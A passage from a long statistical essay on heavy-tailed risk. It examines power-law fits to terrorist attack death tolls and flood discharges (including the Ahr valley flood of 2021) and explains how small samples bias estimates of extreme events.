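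The statistician Frederic Schoenberg proposed a tapered power law, which is also used for earthquakes and wildfires. Its tail is lighter than that of a pure power law, so under this model the New York attack might be an outlier after all. The earlier comparison gave no reason to prefer a power law with an exponential cut-off, but it also gave little reason to exclude one, because a taper that began at several thousand deaths would be almost undetectable in a record with only one attack of that size.

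George Mohler, a mathematician, found signs of a bend much lower down. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance depends mostly on the many moderate attacks, because at the far end of the tail the observed and fitted exceedance probabilities are both close to zero and cannot differ by much. Choosing a threshold by this distance can therefore give a power law that fits attacks with 20 deaths well and those with 200 badly. Mohler fitted two power laws, joined at 80 deaths, to attacks with explosives. This reduced the estimated chance of an explosive attack as large as the one in New York from 37% to about 4%. But Mohler chose the join by eye, and the improvement in fit had a p-value of 0.07. Only 43 attacks lay above the join, which he acknowledged may be too few to estimate a tail.

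Mohler also asked what other death tolls the power law would allow. With alpha = 2.4, the largest of 994 attacks has a 5% chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1% chance of killing more than 37,000. If alpha is 2.2, as in some of Clauset and Woodard's resampled records, these tolls rise to 37,000 and 130,000. Mohler doubted that an attack with knives or guns could kill so many people. If it can't, one power law cannot describe all types of attack.

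Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, accept that more flexible curves may fit well but warn that they may also fit noise. Raising the threshold leaves fewer attacks, and a flexible curve can fit a few points closely without predicting the next one. Statisticians have no agreed way to compare curves fitted above different thresholds, because each uses a different amount of data. Clauset and Woodard therefore give some priority to the power law, which is simple and is the only candidate with a published mechanism.

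Clauset, Young and Gleditsch propose one such mechanism in the 2007 paper. They assume that a plot becomes more destructive the longer its planners work on it, but that the authorities may stop it, or the planners may give up, at any time. If potential deaths grow as e^(gt) with planning time t, and the share of plots that survive until t shrinks as e^(−ht), then the share of attacks that kill more than x people is proportional to x^(−h/g), a power law with a = h/g. If the failure rate h is slightly higher than the growth rate g, a is slightly above 1 and alpha slightly above 2.

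This mechanism explains why moderate and large attacks might lie on one curve, but it is weak support for extending that curve without limit. The researchers assume that severity stops growing at some finite level set by the weapon, the target or the planners' resources.

### What counts as an attack, and whether the past is a guide

The shape of the tail also depends on how compilers define an attack. The database used by Clauset and Woodard counts all attacks on one target in one city on one day as one event, so 11 September appears as three events, in New York, Washington and Shanksville. Schoenberg notes that deciding where one attack ends and the next begins can be very difficult, and that compilers' politics may affect whether they call an event terrorism, a battle or part of a war.

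Jeff Gill, a political scientist, thinks some events in the database are better described as war crimes. The Global Terrorism Database includes a massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994 that the other database omits, with 1,180 reported deaths. Gill also questions whether deaths measure what matters. In May 2013 two men killed an off-duty soldier in London, and the murder drew far more attention in Western countries than coordinated attacks that had killed 449 people in Iraq a week earlier. The objection to counting deaths matters for studies of fear and politics, but much less for an argument about expected deaths.

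Gill's stronger objection is that the record mixes different eras. When Clauset and Woodard's method chose a threshold for each resampled record, about half the thresholds were 9 or 10 deaths, but 15% were 4 or 5. Gill takes the two clusters as a sign of two or more periods with different kinds of terrorism. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while Chechen attacks began only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Clauset and Woodard suggest instead that combining several types of attack produces a slight curve in the tail. Under either explanation, the single exponent averages over different periods or types of attack.

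Attacks also cluster, as earthquakes do. Schoenberg compares them to aftershocks but expects the clustering to be weaker. Attack sizes can still follow a power law, but clustering undermines the assumption that each attack is an independent draw, so a record of 994 large attacks may contain less information than 994 independent attacks would.

Forecasts based on past counts can be wrong even when everyone agrees on what to count. Gentry White, a statistician, gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 would have predicted none over the next 40 years, because there had never been one. Three presidents were assassinated between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have predicted about five assassinations in the twentieth century, and there was one.

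Unlike earthquakes, terrorists and governments can also react to a forecast. Schoenberg points out that a prediction may cause the event or help prevent it. Clauset and Woodard add that their data contain only attacks that happened, so their probabilities already include any effect of past prevention. A government cannot use those probabilities to work out what would happen with more or less security, which matters when it sets budgets.

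### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also estimated the chance of another attack as large as the one in New York in the ten years from 2012. They put the New York attack back into the data and considered three levels of terrorism. The lowest was roughly the level of 1998–2002, the middle one matched 2007, and the highest was five times the 2007 level.

| Curve | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
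|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 11.7% | 46.1% | 94.4% |
| Stretched exponential | 7.2% | 30.6% | 82.3% |
| Lognormal | 4.3% | 19.3% | 64.3% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of curve, and it is very hard to predict. The yearly count of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Using a model in which the rate of attacks drifts but tends to return to its average, Mohler separately forecast that the decade would probably have between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths. The middle scenario implies about 1,650, so Mohler considered it the most likely of the three.

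No attack at a single place on a single day in 2012–2021 killed as many people as the one in New York, but terrorism did not become rarer. The Global Terrorism Database listed just over 104,000 attacks for 1970–2011, according to Gill, and lists more than 200,000 for 1970–2020. The nine years from 2012 to 2020 therefore added almost as many attacks as the previous 42, although changes in how the compilers collected reports may explain part of the rise. If 39% of the new attacks were deadly, as in 1970–2007, there were more than 4,000 deadly attacks a year. That places the decade between the middle and highest scenarios, though only roughly, because the two databases count differently.

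A decade without such an attack favors the lognormal over the power law, but not by much. In the middle scenario, the chance of no attack that large was 81% under the lognormal and 54% under the power law, so someone who had thought the two curves equally likely should now give the lognormal a 60% probability. In the highest scenario, the chances were 36% and 6%, and the lognormal's probability would rise to about 86%, still leaving the power law about one chance in seven.

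The result even depends on what counts as one attack. In August 2014 Islamic State attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar, the site of the 2007 bombing. A later estimate put the deaths at roughly 3,000. The attackers executed many of the victims, and others died on the mountain where they had taken refuge. The killings took place over several days and in many villages, so they are many separate events under the rule of one target, one city and one day. If they are counted as one attack, the forecast event happened. In the middle scenario, that would favor the power law over the lognormal by 46 to 19.

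### 7 October 2023

Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, two years after the forecast period ended. If we treat this as one attack, it killed more than twice as many people as any attack in the 1968–2007 data except New York. With a threshold of 10 deaths and a = 1.4, about one attack in 800 above the threshold would be at least this large. We would expect 1.2 attacks of this size among the 994 above the threshold, and about two per decade at the 2007 rate, so under this power law we would have expected one before October 2023.

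The database's rule would instead count the attack on each site as a separate event. The attackers struck a music festival, army bases and more than a dozen towns and kibbutzim. The largest event would be the attack on the Nova music festival, where they killed more than 360 people. About one in 150 attacks above the threshold kills at least that many people, so we would expect between six and seven among 994.

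Neither version confirms or contradicts the power law, but the comparison shows that a fitted exponent applies only to events counted in the same way as those used in the fit. A planner cannot simply read the chance of a day like 7 October from a curve fitted to attacks on single targets, because that day's toll combines deaths from coordinated attacks in many places.

### Fusion and fission

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues first proposed another mechanism in 2005. In this model, fighters belong to clusters that merge when they make contact (fusion) and occasionally scatter when they sense danger (fission). If any fighter can contact any other, two clusters merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes. Merging creates large clusters, and scattering breaks them up into individuals or very small groups. When merging is much more common than scattering, the two processes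 balance when the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−2.5).

The model assumes that casualties are proportional to the size of the cluster involved and that large and small clusters fight equally often. The density exponent for casualties is then also 2.5, close to the 2.4 in the terrorism data. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch doubted early claims that the exponents for all such conflicts would converge on 2.5, because the exponents they found varied so much between weapons and countries.

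*Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (Huo, Manrique and colleagues, 2024) predicts values of alpha between 2.0 and 2.5. Alpha falls to 2.0 if fighters can link up only with others nearby, because large clusters then merge less readily. The exponents for conflicts and terrorism around Israel and Palestine lie roughly in this range, whereas those for conflicts worldwide run from 1.37 to 5.21. For violence between Israel and Palestinian groups, alpha fell from 2.6 to 2.0 after 7 October 2023. The researchers attribute the change to fighting in a small area with restricted communications, which would have forced fighters to rely on nearby contacts.

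This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the change. The power law also fitted less well after 7 October, which they attributed to provisional death tolls that are often rounded to the nearest ten. They also fitted a model to the growth of militant communities on the messaging service Telegram and dated the formation of a giant cluster to 6 October, one day before the attack. They did this after the attack, so the fit does not show that anyone could have used the model as a warning.

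In their example of a risk estimate, an attack with a 10% chance of causing 100 casualties has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 when alpha is 2.0. This is correct for exactly 100 and exactly 1,000 casualties, but planners usually want the chance of at least 1,000. That chance falls with the exponent a rather than alpha, so if the chance of at least 100 were 10%, the chance of at least 1,000 would be 1%.

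Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, apply the model to fighting from 2023 to 2025. They divide each conflict into periods and find an alpha between 2.5 and 3.3 in Yemen until July 2025, and between 2.6 and 2.9 in Syria. In both countries, alpha fell towards 2.5 around the largest battles and then rose to 3.5. They interpret the falls as signs that fighters had formed larger, more robust clusters, and suggest that a falling alpha might one day serve as an early warning.

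The fits are too poor to support much of this. In the last period for Yemen, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.65, meaning the observed and fitted curves differed by as much as 65 percentage points. The distance was about 0.03 in Mohler's fits to terrorist bombings. Abdou and Johnson say they did not test whether other distributions fit better and did not focus on how well the power law fits, because the casualty reports are so rough. Their data include airstrikes and battles between armies as well as attacks by small groups.

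Their version of the model is harder to refute because it allows any alpha from 1.5 to 3.5, depending on how robust large clusters are. An exponent of 3.3 would have contradicted the narrower prediction for Israel and Palestine, but in this version it counts as a sign of fragmented forces. The allowed tail exponents run from a = 0.5, where an unlimited power law has an infinite mean, to a = 2.5, where even the variance is finite. The model may help explain why deaths in conflicts have heavy tails, but a planner cannot use it to determine whether the expected loss is infinite.

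## What flood records show

Gauges measure many rivers every day, so flood records are more regular than terrorism records, and compilers rarely have to argue about what counts as a flood. Hydrologists usually record a flood's peak discharge, the greatest volume of water that passes a point each second, and most flood statistics describe only discharge. But a flood's size can also be measured by its water level, which matters to people on the bank, or by the damage it does, which matters to the argument for unlimited prevention.

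### From rain to damage

When a quantity rises as the power k of another, as in the earlier example of flow and damage, its tail exponent is a/k, where a is the tail exponent of the original quantity. Its xi is k times as large. The river Ahr shows how much this matters.

Vorogushyn and colleagues converted flows at the Altenahr gauge into water levels. A flow of 609 cubic metres per second (m³/s) corresponds to a level of 5.46 m, and 1,090 m³/s to 7.29 m. The second flow is 79% larger but the level only 34% higher, so in this range the level rises roughly with the square root of the flow. The Ahr's tail exponent of about 3.8 for flow would become about 7.7 for level. Doubling the level would then divide the exceedance probability by about 200, compared with 14 for doubling the flow.

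River discharge has a heavier tail than rainfall. Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021*, simulated the storm that flooded the Ahr as it might occur in a climate 2°C warmer. Rainfall over the area rose by 18%, but peak flow at Altenahr rose by 39%, roughly with the square of the rainfall. This relationship is based on only two values each for rainfall and peak flow, so it may not hold for much larger floods.

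Damage is harder to predict from discharge. A river does little damage until it overflows its banks, and then the damage depends on what people have built beside it. The Ahr's peak flow in 2021 was about the same as in 1804, but Ludwig and colleagues report that the flooded areas and depths differed greatly in some places, partly because land use in the valley had changed. They cite an estimated total loss of €46 billion from the July 2021 floods, including €33 billion in Germany.

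Heavy tails are also common in flood loss data, but they need not come from heavy tails in river discharge. Losses can jump when water overtops a dike, even if discharge has a thin tail. The loss in one small valley cannot exceed the value of everything in it, however heavy the tail of discharge, and a national loss also depends on how many valleys the same storm hits. Even a well-established power law for discharge would therefore not prove premise 1, which is about losses.

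### The Mississippi flood of 1993

Hydrologists disagree about whether discharge follows a power law. The standard method in the United States fits a log-Pearson III distribution to the largest flow in each year, which assumes that the logarithms of the flows follow a bell curve that may be skewed. If the skew is zero, the flows are lognormal; if it is negative, they have an upper limit; and if it is positive, their tail is close to a power law. Hydrologists estimate the skew from the record, so the method can produce almost any kind of tail.

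Malamud, Turcotte and Barton (1996), in *The 1993 Mississippi river flood*, compared the log-Pearson III method with a power law at Keokuk, Iowa. Log-Pearson III gave the 1993 flood a return period of about 1,000 years, and the power law gave about 100. The chance of at least one such flood during a 50-year project is about 5% under the first estimate and about 40% under the second. The researchers preferred the power law and warned that dams might need more conservative designs.

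The two methods also used different data. The official method takes one flow from each year, so it discards the second-largest flood of a wet year and keeps the largest flow of a dry year, however small. The power law was fitted to a partial-duration series, which includes every separate flood above a threshold. If floods above a given size occur N times a year on average, and independently, the chance that the year's largest flow exceeds that size is 1 − e^(−N):

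| Floods above this size per year | Chance that the year's largest flow exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.995% |

For rare floods, the average number per year above a given size is almost identical to the probability that the year's largest flood exceeds that size. For common floods the two differ, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. So even if individual floods follow a perfect power law, a plot of only the yearly maxima bends at the low end. Malamud and colleagues argue that this artificial bend makes severe floods look rarer than they are. They are right that a curve fitted to all the yearly maxima can carry the bend into the tail, but correcting this mistake doesn't show that the tail is a power law.

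The 1993 flood isn't conclusive evidence either. A river has about a 10% chance of a 1,000-year flood in any given century, so a hundred independent rivers would produce about one every decade. The river that flooded would naturally attract attention, and the researchers studied the Mississippi after it had flooded.

Krajewski, Otto and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Turcotte's approach*, repeated the comparison at 62 gauges in Iowa. They fitted the power law by maximum likelihood and used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, as Clauset and colleagues did for terrorism. The power law again gave larger estimates of rare floods than log-Pearson III, so the disagreement is not limited to Keokuk or to the older fitting method. The larger estimates are more cautious, but comparing two extrapolations cannot show which is more accurate.

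Floods that occurred before the gauges were installed provide a better test. In *The applicability of power-law frequency statistics to floods*, Malamud and Turcotte (2006) consider the power law a good approximation for medium and large earthquakes, landslides and forest fires, but treat its fit to floods as an open question. They use both gauge records and paleofloods, which are ancient floods that geologists reconstruct from flood deposits.

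### Lees Ferry and dragon-kings

The gauge record for the Colorado River at Lees Ferry, Arizona, begins in 1921. A sheltered site there called Axehandle Alcove preserves sediment from more than 15 floods over about 4,500 years. The largest of these floods peaked at about 14,000 m³/s between 1,200 and 1,600 years ago.

Malamud and colleagues extended a power law from the gauge record and found return periods broadly consistent with the inferred 100-year and 1,000-year paleofloods. Log-Pearson III gave return periods orders of magnitude longer. This comparison is better evidence for the power law than the Mississippi flood is, because the paleofloods provide an independent check.

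The gap is much smaller in O'Connor and colleagues' *Large Floods on the Colorado River* (1994). From the gauge record alone, they estimated the 1,000-year flood at 8,468 m³/s, with a standard error of 1,401. Adding the sediment record raised the estimate to 9,708 m³/s and cut the standard error to 562. The increase is smaller than the gauge-only standard error, so the gauge record was mainly imprecise rather than badly misleading.

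The flood of 14,000 m³/s is well above both estimates. It may simply be a rare flood from the same distribution as the others. If we extend a power law through the 100-year and 1,000-year floods from the combined record, a flood this large has a return period of roughly 10,000 years. The chance of at least one in 4,500 years is then a little over one in three, so finding one is not suspicious. This check is somewhat circular because the sediment record helped to determine the curve.

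The other possibility is that the flood was a "dragon-king". Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, use this term for an extreme event that belongs to a different population from the rest, typically because it was amplified by a mechanism that is not fully active in smaller events. As an example, they describe a model from Sachs, Yoder and colleagues (2012), *Black swans, power laws, and dragon-kings*, which also covers floods. In the model, blocks joined by springs are dragged across a rough surface. The sizes of most slips follow a power law, but if the springs are stiff, all the blocks sometimes slip together, and this happens far more often than the power law predicts.

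We cannot tell from a single flood which of the two explanations is right. To call it a dragon-king, we would need evidence that it had a different cause from ordinary floods, such as an unusual type of storm. The distinction matters for prevention because dragon-kings could be much more likely than a curve fitted to ordinary floods suggests.

The largest flood was probably well below a physical limit. *Large Floods on the Colorado River* compares it with the largest flows measured in American basins of various sizes. The upper envelope of those measurements is about 43,000 m³/s for a basin of this size, three times the largest flood recorded in the sediment.

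### Why floods have heavy tails

Fitted values of xi for rivers are usually positive. The average was 0.40 across 162 catchments (areas of land that drain into a river above a given point) in dry regions around the world. In the eastern United States, 9% of 572 gauges had values above 0.33. In the Appalachians, 28% of 104 catchments had values above 0.5, which would mean an infinite variance. But Macdonald, Merz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heavy-tailed flood peak distributions* that the Appalachian estimates came from 30-year records, while the eastern gauges had at least 75 years. None of the averages is near 1, where the mean discharge would become infinite.

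Short records make it hard to measure the tail directly, so hydrologists also look for physical causes. Merz and other hydrologists set out nine hypotheses in a 2022 review. They rated how well physical reasoning supports each one, and how many kinds of study bear on it and agree:

| Proposed cause of heavy flood tails | Plausibility | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed rainfall | Low | Robust |
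| The main process that causes floods, such as rain or snowmelt | Medium | Medium |
| A mixture of flood types | High | Limited |
| A catchment that responds disproportionately to heavy rain | High | Robust |
| A dry climate | High | Robust |
| A small catchment | Low | Limited |
| Reservoirs | High | Medium |
| Rivers joining | Low | Limited |
| Dikes, until they fail | High | Limited |

The best-supported explanation for heavy-tailed floods is that a catchment's runoff increases proportionally more than its rainfall, so even thin-tailed rainfall can produce them. Soil absorbs much of the water from an ordinary storm, but once the soil is full, most of the additional rain runs straight into the river. If 20% of a 50 mm rainfall reaches the river but 60% of a 100 mm rainfall does, doubling the rain increases the runoff sixfold, from 10 mm to 60 mm.

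Dry climates strengthen the effect. In a wet catchment, the soil is nearly always damp and a large share of the rain runs off in every storm. In a dry one, that share is usually small but occasionally very large. Of two Austrian catchments, the one with 760 mm of rain a year had a heavier flood tail than the one with 1,800 mm. Snowmelt weakens the effect, because the energy available to melt snow limits how fast water can reach the river.

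Rainfall received a low rating, but its tail can still matter. In the simulation study *What controls the tail behaviour of flood series*, Macdonald, Merz and colleagues generated 6,000-year rainfall series with different tails for an artificial catchment of 50 km². Whenever an underground store filled up, additional water ran off very quickly. This threshold made the flood tail heavier, but only up to a certain return period. Beyond it, the tail of the rainfall increasingly determined the tail of the floods. That return period depended on the size of the store relative to yearly rainfall. A gauge record of a few decades may therefore reveal how the soil fills up but very little about the tail beyond that return period.

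A single curve fitted to several types of flood can look heavy-tailed even if each type has a thin tail. On the American east coast, for example, ordinary storms cause most floods, but a hurricane occasionally causes a much larger one. A mixture of a few thin-tailed distributions is still thin-tailed, so extending the fitted curve far enough would exaggerate the risk. But ignoring the hurricanes would understate the risk at the sizes planners usually care about.

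A reservoir can make the tail heavier without increasing the danger. It can hold back most of a small flood, but an extreme flood fills it and passes through with little reduction. The tail gets heavier because the small floods have shrunk, even if no flood has become larger. Dikes, by contrast, increase peaks downstream because they keep water off the floodplain. When they break, water escapes and the downstream peak falls. In simulations of the lower Rhine, allowing for such breaches reduced xi from 0.24 to 0.17.

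In 2025, Macdonald and colleagues studied how xi changes when rainfall and soil vary from place to place. They simulated 7,000 years of floods in 163 catchments of 200 to 30,000 km², using 375 combinations of rainfall and soil conditions. Each tenfold increase in catchment area lowered xi by about 0.04. In large catchments, xi also fell as rainfall became more uneven, probably because a flood from one local storm flattens out on its way downstream. Whether rapid runoff began locally or across the whole catchment had no clear effect on xi.

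Wang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about rainfall in 2023, from simulations of five German catchments. Macdonald and colleagues think the results differ because Wang's group kept rainfall very uneven every day, when it is that uneven on fewer than 5% of real days. This is a reasonable criticism, but both results come from models. Observations are inconsistent even on the effect of catchment size. In the eastern United States, xi fell as area increased, but a larger set of gauges across the whole country showed no such trend.

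In the 2025 simulations, when the soil store was small and rainfall had a thin tail, floods increased sharply at a low return period and then levelled off. The GEV cannot follow this S-shape, however much data it is fitted to, so it overestimated the rarest floods even with 7,000 years of data.

### The Ahr valley in July 2021

On 14 July 2021, very heavy rain fell on western Germany and neighboring countries. The resulting floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, including 134 in the Ahr valley. The water destroyed the Altenahr gauge before the river peaked, so nobody measured the highest flow. A reconstruction from flood marks put it between 1,000 and 1,200 m³/s. Vorogushyn and colleagues used 1,090 m³/s for the 2021 peak, the same value they estimated for the flood of 1804.

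The gauge record used in the analysis covers the 74 years from 1946 to 2019. Its largest flow was 236 m³/s, in June 2016, less than a quarter of the peak in 2021. A generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution fitted these years very well, with a shape parameter of xi = 0.06, which is an almost exponential tail. The fit gave a 100-year flood of 227 m³/s and a return period of more than 100 million years for the 2021 flood.

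People in the valley had seen such floods before. Seven years before the disaster, Roggenkamp and Herget (2014), in *Reconstructing Peak Discharges of Historic Floods of the River Ahr, Germany*, estimated the peaks of five earlier floods from flood marks, documents and old photographs. Their best estimates at Altenahr are 500 m³/s for 1910 and 1,090 m³/s for 1804, with a range of 850 to 1,440 for the 1804 flood, whose peak was scaled from a reconstruction at a village downstream. The floods of 1888, 1918 and 1920 were smaller, between 170 and 280 m³/s. The official 100-year estimate left out all five because continuous measurements began only in 1946.

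Vorogushyn and colleagues added these five floods and filled the unmeasured years by resampling ordinary flows from the gauge record. They did not include the 2021 flood in either fit, so officials could have made the same calculation before it happened. The median xi rose to 0.26:

| | Gauge record only | With historical floods (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 227 m³/s | 315 m³/s (269–365) |
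| 1,000-year flood | 322 m³/s | 609 m³/s (465–795) |
| Return period of a flood of 1,090 m³/s | over 100 million years | about 8,700 years (2,600–58,700) |

The old hazard map for extreme floods probably assumed a flow of about 286 m³/s, 1.26 times the 100-year flood estimated from the gauge record. The fit to that record gave this flow a return period of 419 years, but on the new estimate it is smaller than a 100-year flood. Three floods exceeded it in 218 years, in 1804, 1910 and 2021, whereas a 419-year flood should occur about once in twice that time.

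### Why the second fit still misses the largest floods

Even with the historical floods included, the fitted curve runs well below the largest ones. The floods of 1804 and 1910 lie outside its 90% interval, and the interval for the 1,000-year flood has an upper limit of 795 m³/s. The extended series covers between 228 and 260 years, nearly all with modest floods. A GEV has only three parameters, so the many ordinary years largely determine its shape, and it cannot bend sharply upward to reach a few extreme floods.

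The historical floods may be that rare, in which case the valley has been unlucky. Vorogushyn and colleagues consider another explanation, that the record mixes two populations of floods. Most of the yearly maxima on the Ahr come in winter, but the floods of 1804, 1888, 1910, 2016 and 2021 all came in June or July. The largest floods may occur only with an unusual summer storm, or with soil conditions that send far more of the rain into the river. If so, they resemble Sornette's dragon-kings, and no single GEV can describe both populations.

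In a mixed population, the more dangerous type of flood determines the risk of an extreme flood. Suppose that winter storms produce a flow of 1,090 m³/s once in 100 million years, but summer storms do so once in 500 years. The return period for that flow is then 500 years, however many quiet winters the record contains. Fitting each type separately and combining the results solves this problem, but it requires enough floods of each type, and the Ahr has very few large summer floods.

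Sediment provides a longer record. *Sediments of the Ahr river show recurring high-magnitude flood events* (idw, 2026) reports that a study led by Leipzig University found deposits from the floods of 2021, 1910 and 1804, and from a previously unknown flood near the end of the fifth century. Judged by their deposits, all four were comparably intense. Smaller floods left no trace, so the sediment can help estimate how often large floods happen but not the distribution of ordinary ones.

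The sediment suggests that the second fit is reasonable for floods like 1910 but probably still underestimates how often floods like 2021 occur. The deposits are only a rough guide to discharge, because the 1910 flood left one comparable to the others although its estimated flow was less than half that of 1804. On the second fit, a flow of at least 500 m³/s has a return period of about 500 years, which implies about three such floods in 1,500 years, close to the four in the sediment. But at least two of those four, in 1804 and 2021, reached about 1,090 m³/s. If the return period for that flow is 8,700 years, the chance of two or more in 1,500 years is only about 1%. At 2,600 years, the lower end of the interval, it is about 11%.

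The dates are also very uneven, with three floods since 1804 and none in the 1,300 years before that. Some deposits may be missing, since the researchers describe their count as a minimum, or large floods may cluster in certain periods. The researchers found no clear link between the Ahr's floods and Central Europe's climate history, though the large documented floods occurred mainly in summer. If the flood rate changes over time, a single return period is at best an average, and the warming that Ludwig and colleagues simulated would make the past an even poorer guide.

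### Putting the worst case on the map

German flood maps show a frequent flood, a 100-year flood and an extreme flood. The 100-year map determines where the law restricts building, while the extreme map guides evacuation plans and precautions in buildings. The states define "extreme" differently. Brandenburg and Saxony-Anhalt use a 200-year flood, Lower Saxony multiplies the 100-year flood by 1.6, and Baden-Württemberg uses roughly a 1,000-year flood.

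Vorogushyn and colleagues propose a national standard of about 1,000 years, calculated with historical floods where possible. They also want maps to show the area that the largest reliably documented flood or a realistic worst case would cover. A worst case might combine a shifted or intensified storm with failed flood defenses and blocked bridges. Maps could show this area as an additional outline.

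Researchers tested the idea on the lower Ahr by simulating the 1804 flood's peak discharge in today's valley. The simulated flood covered almost the same area as the real one in 2021, and far more of the town of Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler than the official map for an extreme flood had shown. Of the 134 people who died, 69 lived in that town. The simulated flood was slightly too small, mainly because debris had blocked bridges in 2021 and raised the water behind them, so even the correct discharge would not have predicted the full extent of the flooding.

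The additional outline would be a form of worst-case planning, since it would show a possible flood whatever its estimated return period. Officials could therefore draw it without first settling whether that period is 500 years or 8,700. It would be used mainly to identify areas to evacuate, and would not require defenses high enough to stop the flood. Vorogushyn and colleagues expect such maps to help in future floods, but consider it speculative whether better maps would have saved lives in 2021, because that would have depended on local emergency managers' decisions.

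## How small samples mislead

The Ahr's gauge record understated the danger because it began after the floods of 1804 and 1910. A record that happens to include a rare, extremely large event can overstate the danger. Both errors are easiest to see when the true distribution is known, as in the invented terrorism example, where every attack kills at least 10 people, the tail exponent is exactly 1.4 and the true average is 35 deaths.

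### Why the average usually looks too low

The largest of n events is typically about as big as the size that one event in n exceeds. For a power law with threshold u, that size is

u × n^(1/a)

With a = 1.4, the typical largest toll is about 270 deaths in a record of 100 attacks and 1,390 in a record of 1,000. Under the exponential distribution with the same average, it would rise only from 125 to 183. For the heavy-tailed distribution, Newman derives the same growth rate for the average largest toll, which in this example is about three times the typical one because a few records contain an extremely deadly attack.

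Events bigger than any in the record contribute to the true mean but not to the observed average. The share of the true mean that lies beyond the typical largest event is

n^(−(a − 1)/a)

| Tail exponent a | Share beyond the typical largest of 100 events | Share beyond the typical largest of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.4 | 27% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |

Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, instead averages the hidden share over all possible records, which gives slightly lower figures. For any continuous distribution, the chance that the next event sets a new record is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 101 after 100 attacks. If the next attack sets a record, it is the largest of 101, and its average toll is about 850. Attacks beyond the old record therefore account for 850/101, or about 8.4, of the 35 deaths expected from the next attack, which is 24%. Under the exponential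 distribution, they would account for 4%.

We can't tell how heavy a tail is from the number of records, because the chance of a new record is the same for thin and heavy tails. The formula in *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (Schumann, Moloney and Davidsen, 2011) gives about five expected records in the first 100 independent events and only two or three more in the next 900. The size of the records does depend on the tail. A new record is on average 3.5 times the old one under our power law, but only 25 deaths higher under the exponential. Schumann and colleagues warn that flood defenses designed for the worst flood so far will not be ready for every future flood. Such defenses are likely to fall further short when the tail is heavier.

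Most records of heavy-tailed losses have an average below the true mean. The few records that contain an extremely large loss have averages high enough to offset the rest, so the averages of all possible records still average out to the true mean. In Taleb's simulations with a = 1.25, about 80% of records of 1,000 events had an average below the true mean. For long records with a between 1 and 2, this proportion approaches 1/a, which is about 71% for a = 1.4 and 91% for a = 1.1.

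### When one event dominates

Suppose the true average is 35 deaths per attack. In a record of 100 attacks, the first 99 kill 26 people on average, which is typical in this example when none is very large, and the last kills 2,749. The average rises to 53, about 50% too high. If an analyst discards the last attack as an outlier, the average falls back to 26, about 25% too low. Attacks that large belong to the distribution, but only about one in 26 records of 100 attacks should contain one.

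A wide gap between the largest event and the next is weak evidence that the largest is an outlier. *Theory of Financial Risk* gives the largest value from a power law as typically about 2^(1/a) times the second largest, or 1.6 times for a = 1.4. The New York attack killed about 5.5 times as many people as the next largest attack in the data. The chance of a ratio above r is r^(−a), however long the record, so with a = 1.4 a ratio of at least 5.5 has a 9% chance.

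In a small data set, leaving out one extreme value can make the result of a standard test for heavy tails insignificant, as Franke, Wergen and Krug (2014) point out in *Correlations of record events as a test for heavy-tailed distributions*. They designed a test to withstand such removals and tried it on random sets of 64 papers from a citation database known to have a heavy tail. In one set, the most cited paper had more than ten times as many citations as the next. When they removed it, one of the two signs of a heavy tail used in their test disappeared.

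Extreme floods often prompt the studies that analyse them. In December 2015 the river Lune in northwest England reached 1,740 m³/s, the highest flow ever measured on a British river. Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the river's yearly maxima since 1968. The estimated return period for a flow of that size was about 2,600 years without the 2015 flood and 188 years with it. Including that one flood also raised the shape parameter from −0.07 to 0.04, which changed the fitted distribution from one with an upper limit to one with a slightly heavy tail. A flood in 1995 had already exceeded the upper limit estimated from earlier years, so that estimate had implied such a flood was impossible.

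If a flood prompts a study, the estimates will be biased whether analysts keep that flood in the data or drop it. Barlow and colleagues calculate this bias for exponential data, assuming that analysts wait for an event above a set level and then fit the curve. If that level is the true 100-year flood, their formulas imply that keeping the last flood makes estimated return levels about 17% too high on average, while dropping it makes them about 5% too low. In their simulations, the bias was greater for heavier tails. The same problem affects studies of terrorism prompted by 11 September.

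### How many events an average needs

When losses have a thin tail, four times as much data halves the error in their average. If they instead follow a power law with an exponent a between 1 and 2, halving the error in a large sample takes 2^(a/(a − 1)) times as much data, which is about 11 times as much for a = 1.4 and about 2,000 times as much for a = 1.1.

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures this effect with kappa, a number that describes how slowly an average settles as data accumulate. Kappa is 0 for a normal distribution and close to 1 when additional data barely help. Taleb also calculates how many observations from another distribution are needed for an average as accurate as that of 30 normal observations with the same typical spread. The number is 543 for a power law with a = 3 and more than a billion when a is about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular 80/20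 rule.

These answers are too high because the shortcut formula behind them does not follow from his definition of kappa. When a = 3, the variance is finite, and a direct calculation shows that 114 observations are always enough. When a = 1.14, the definition gives between one and two million observations.

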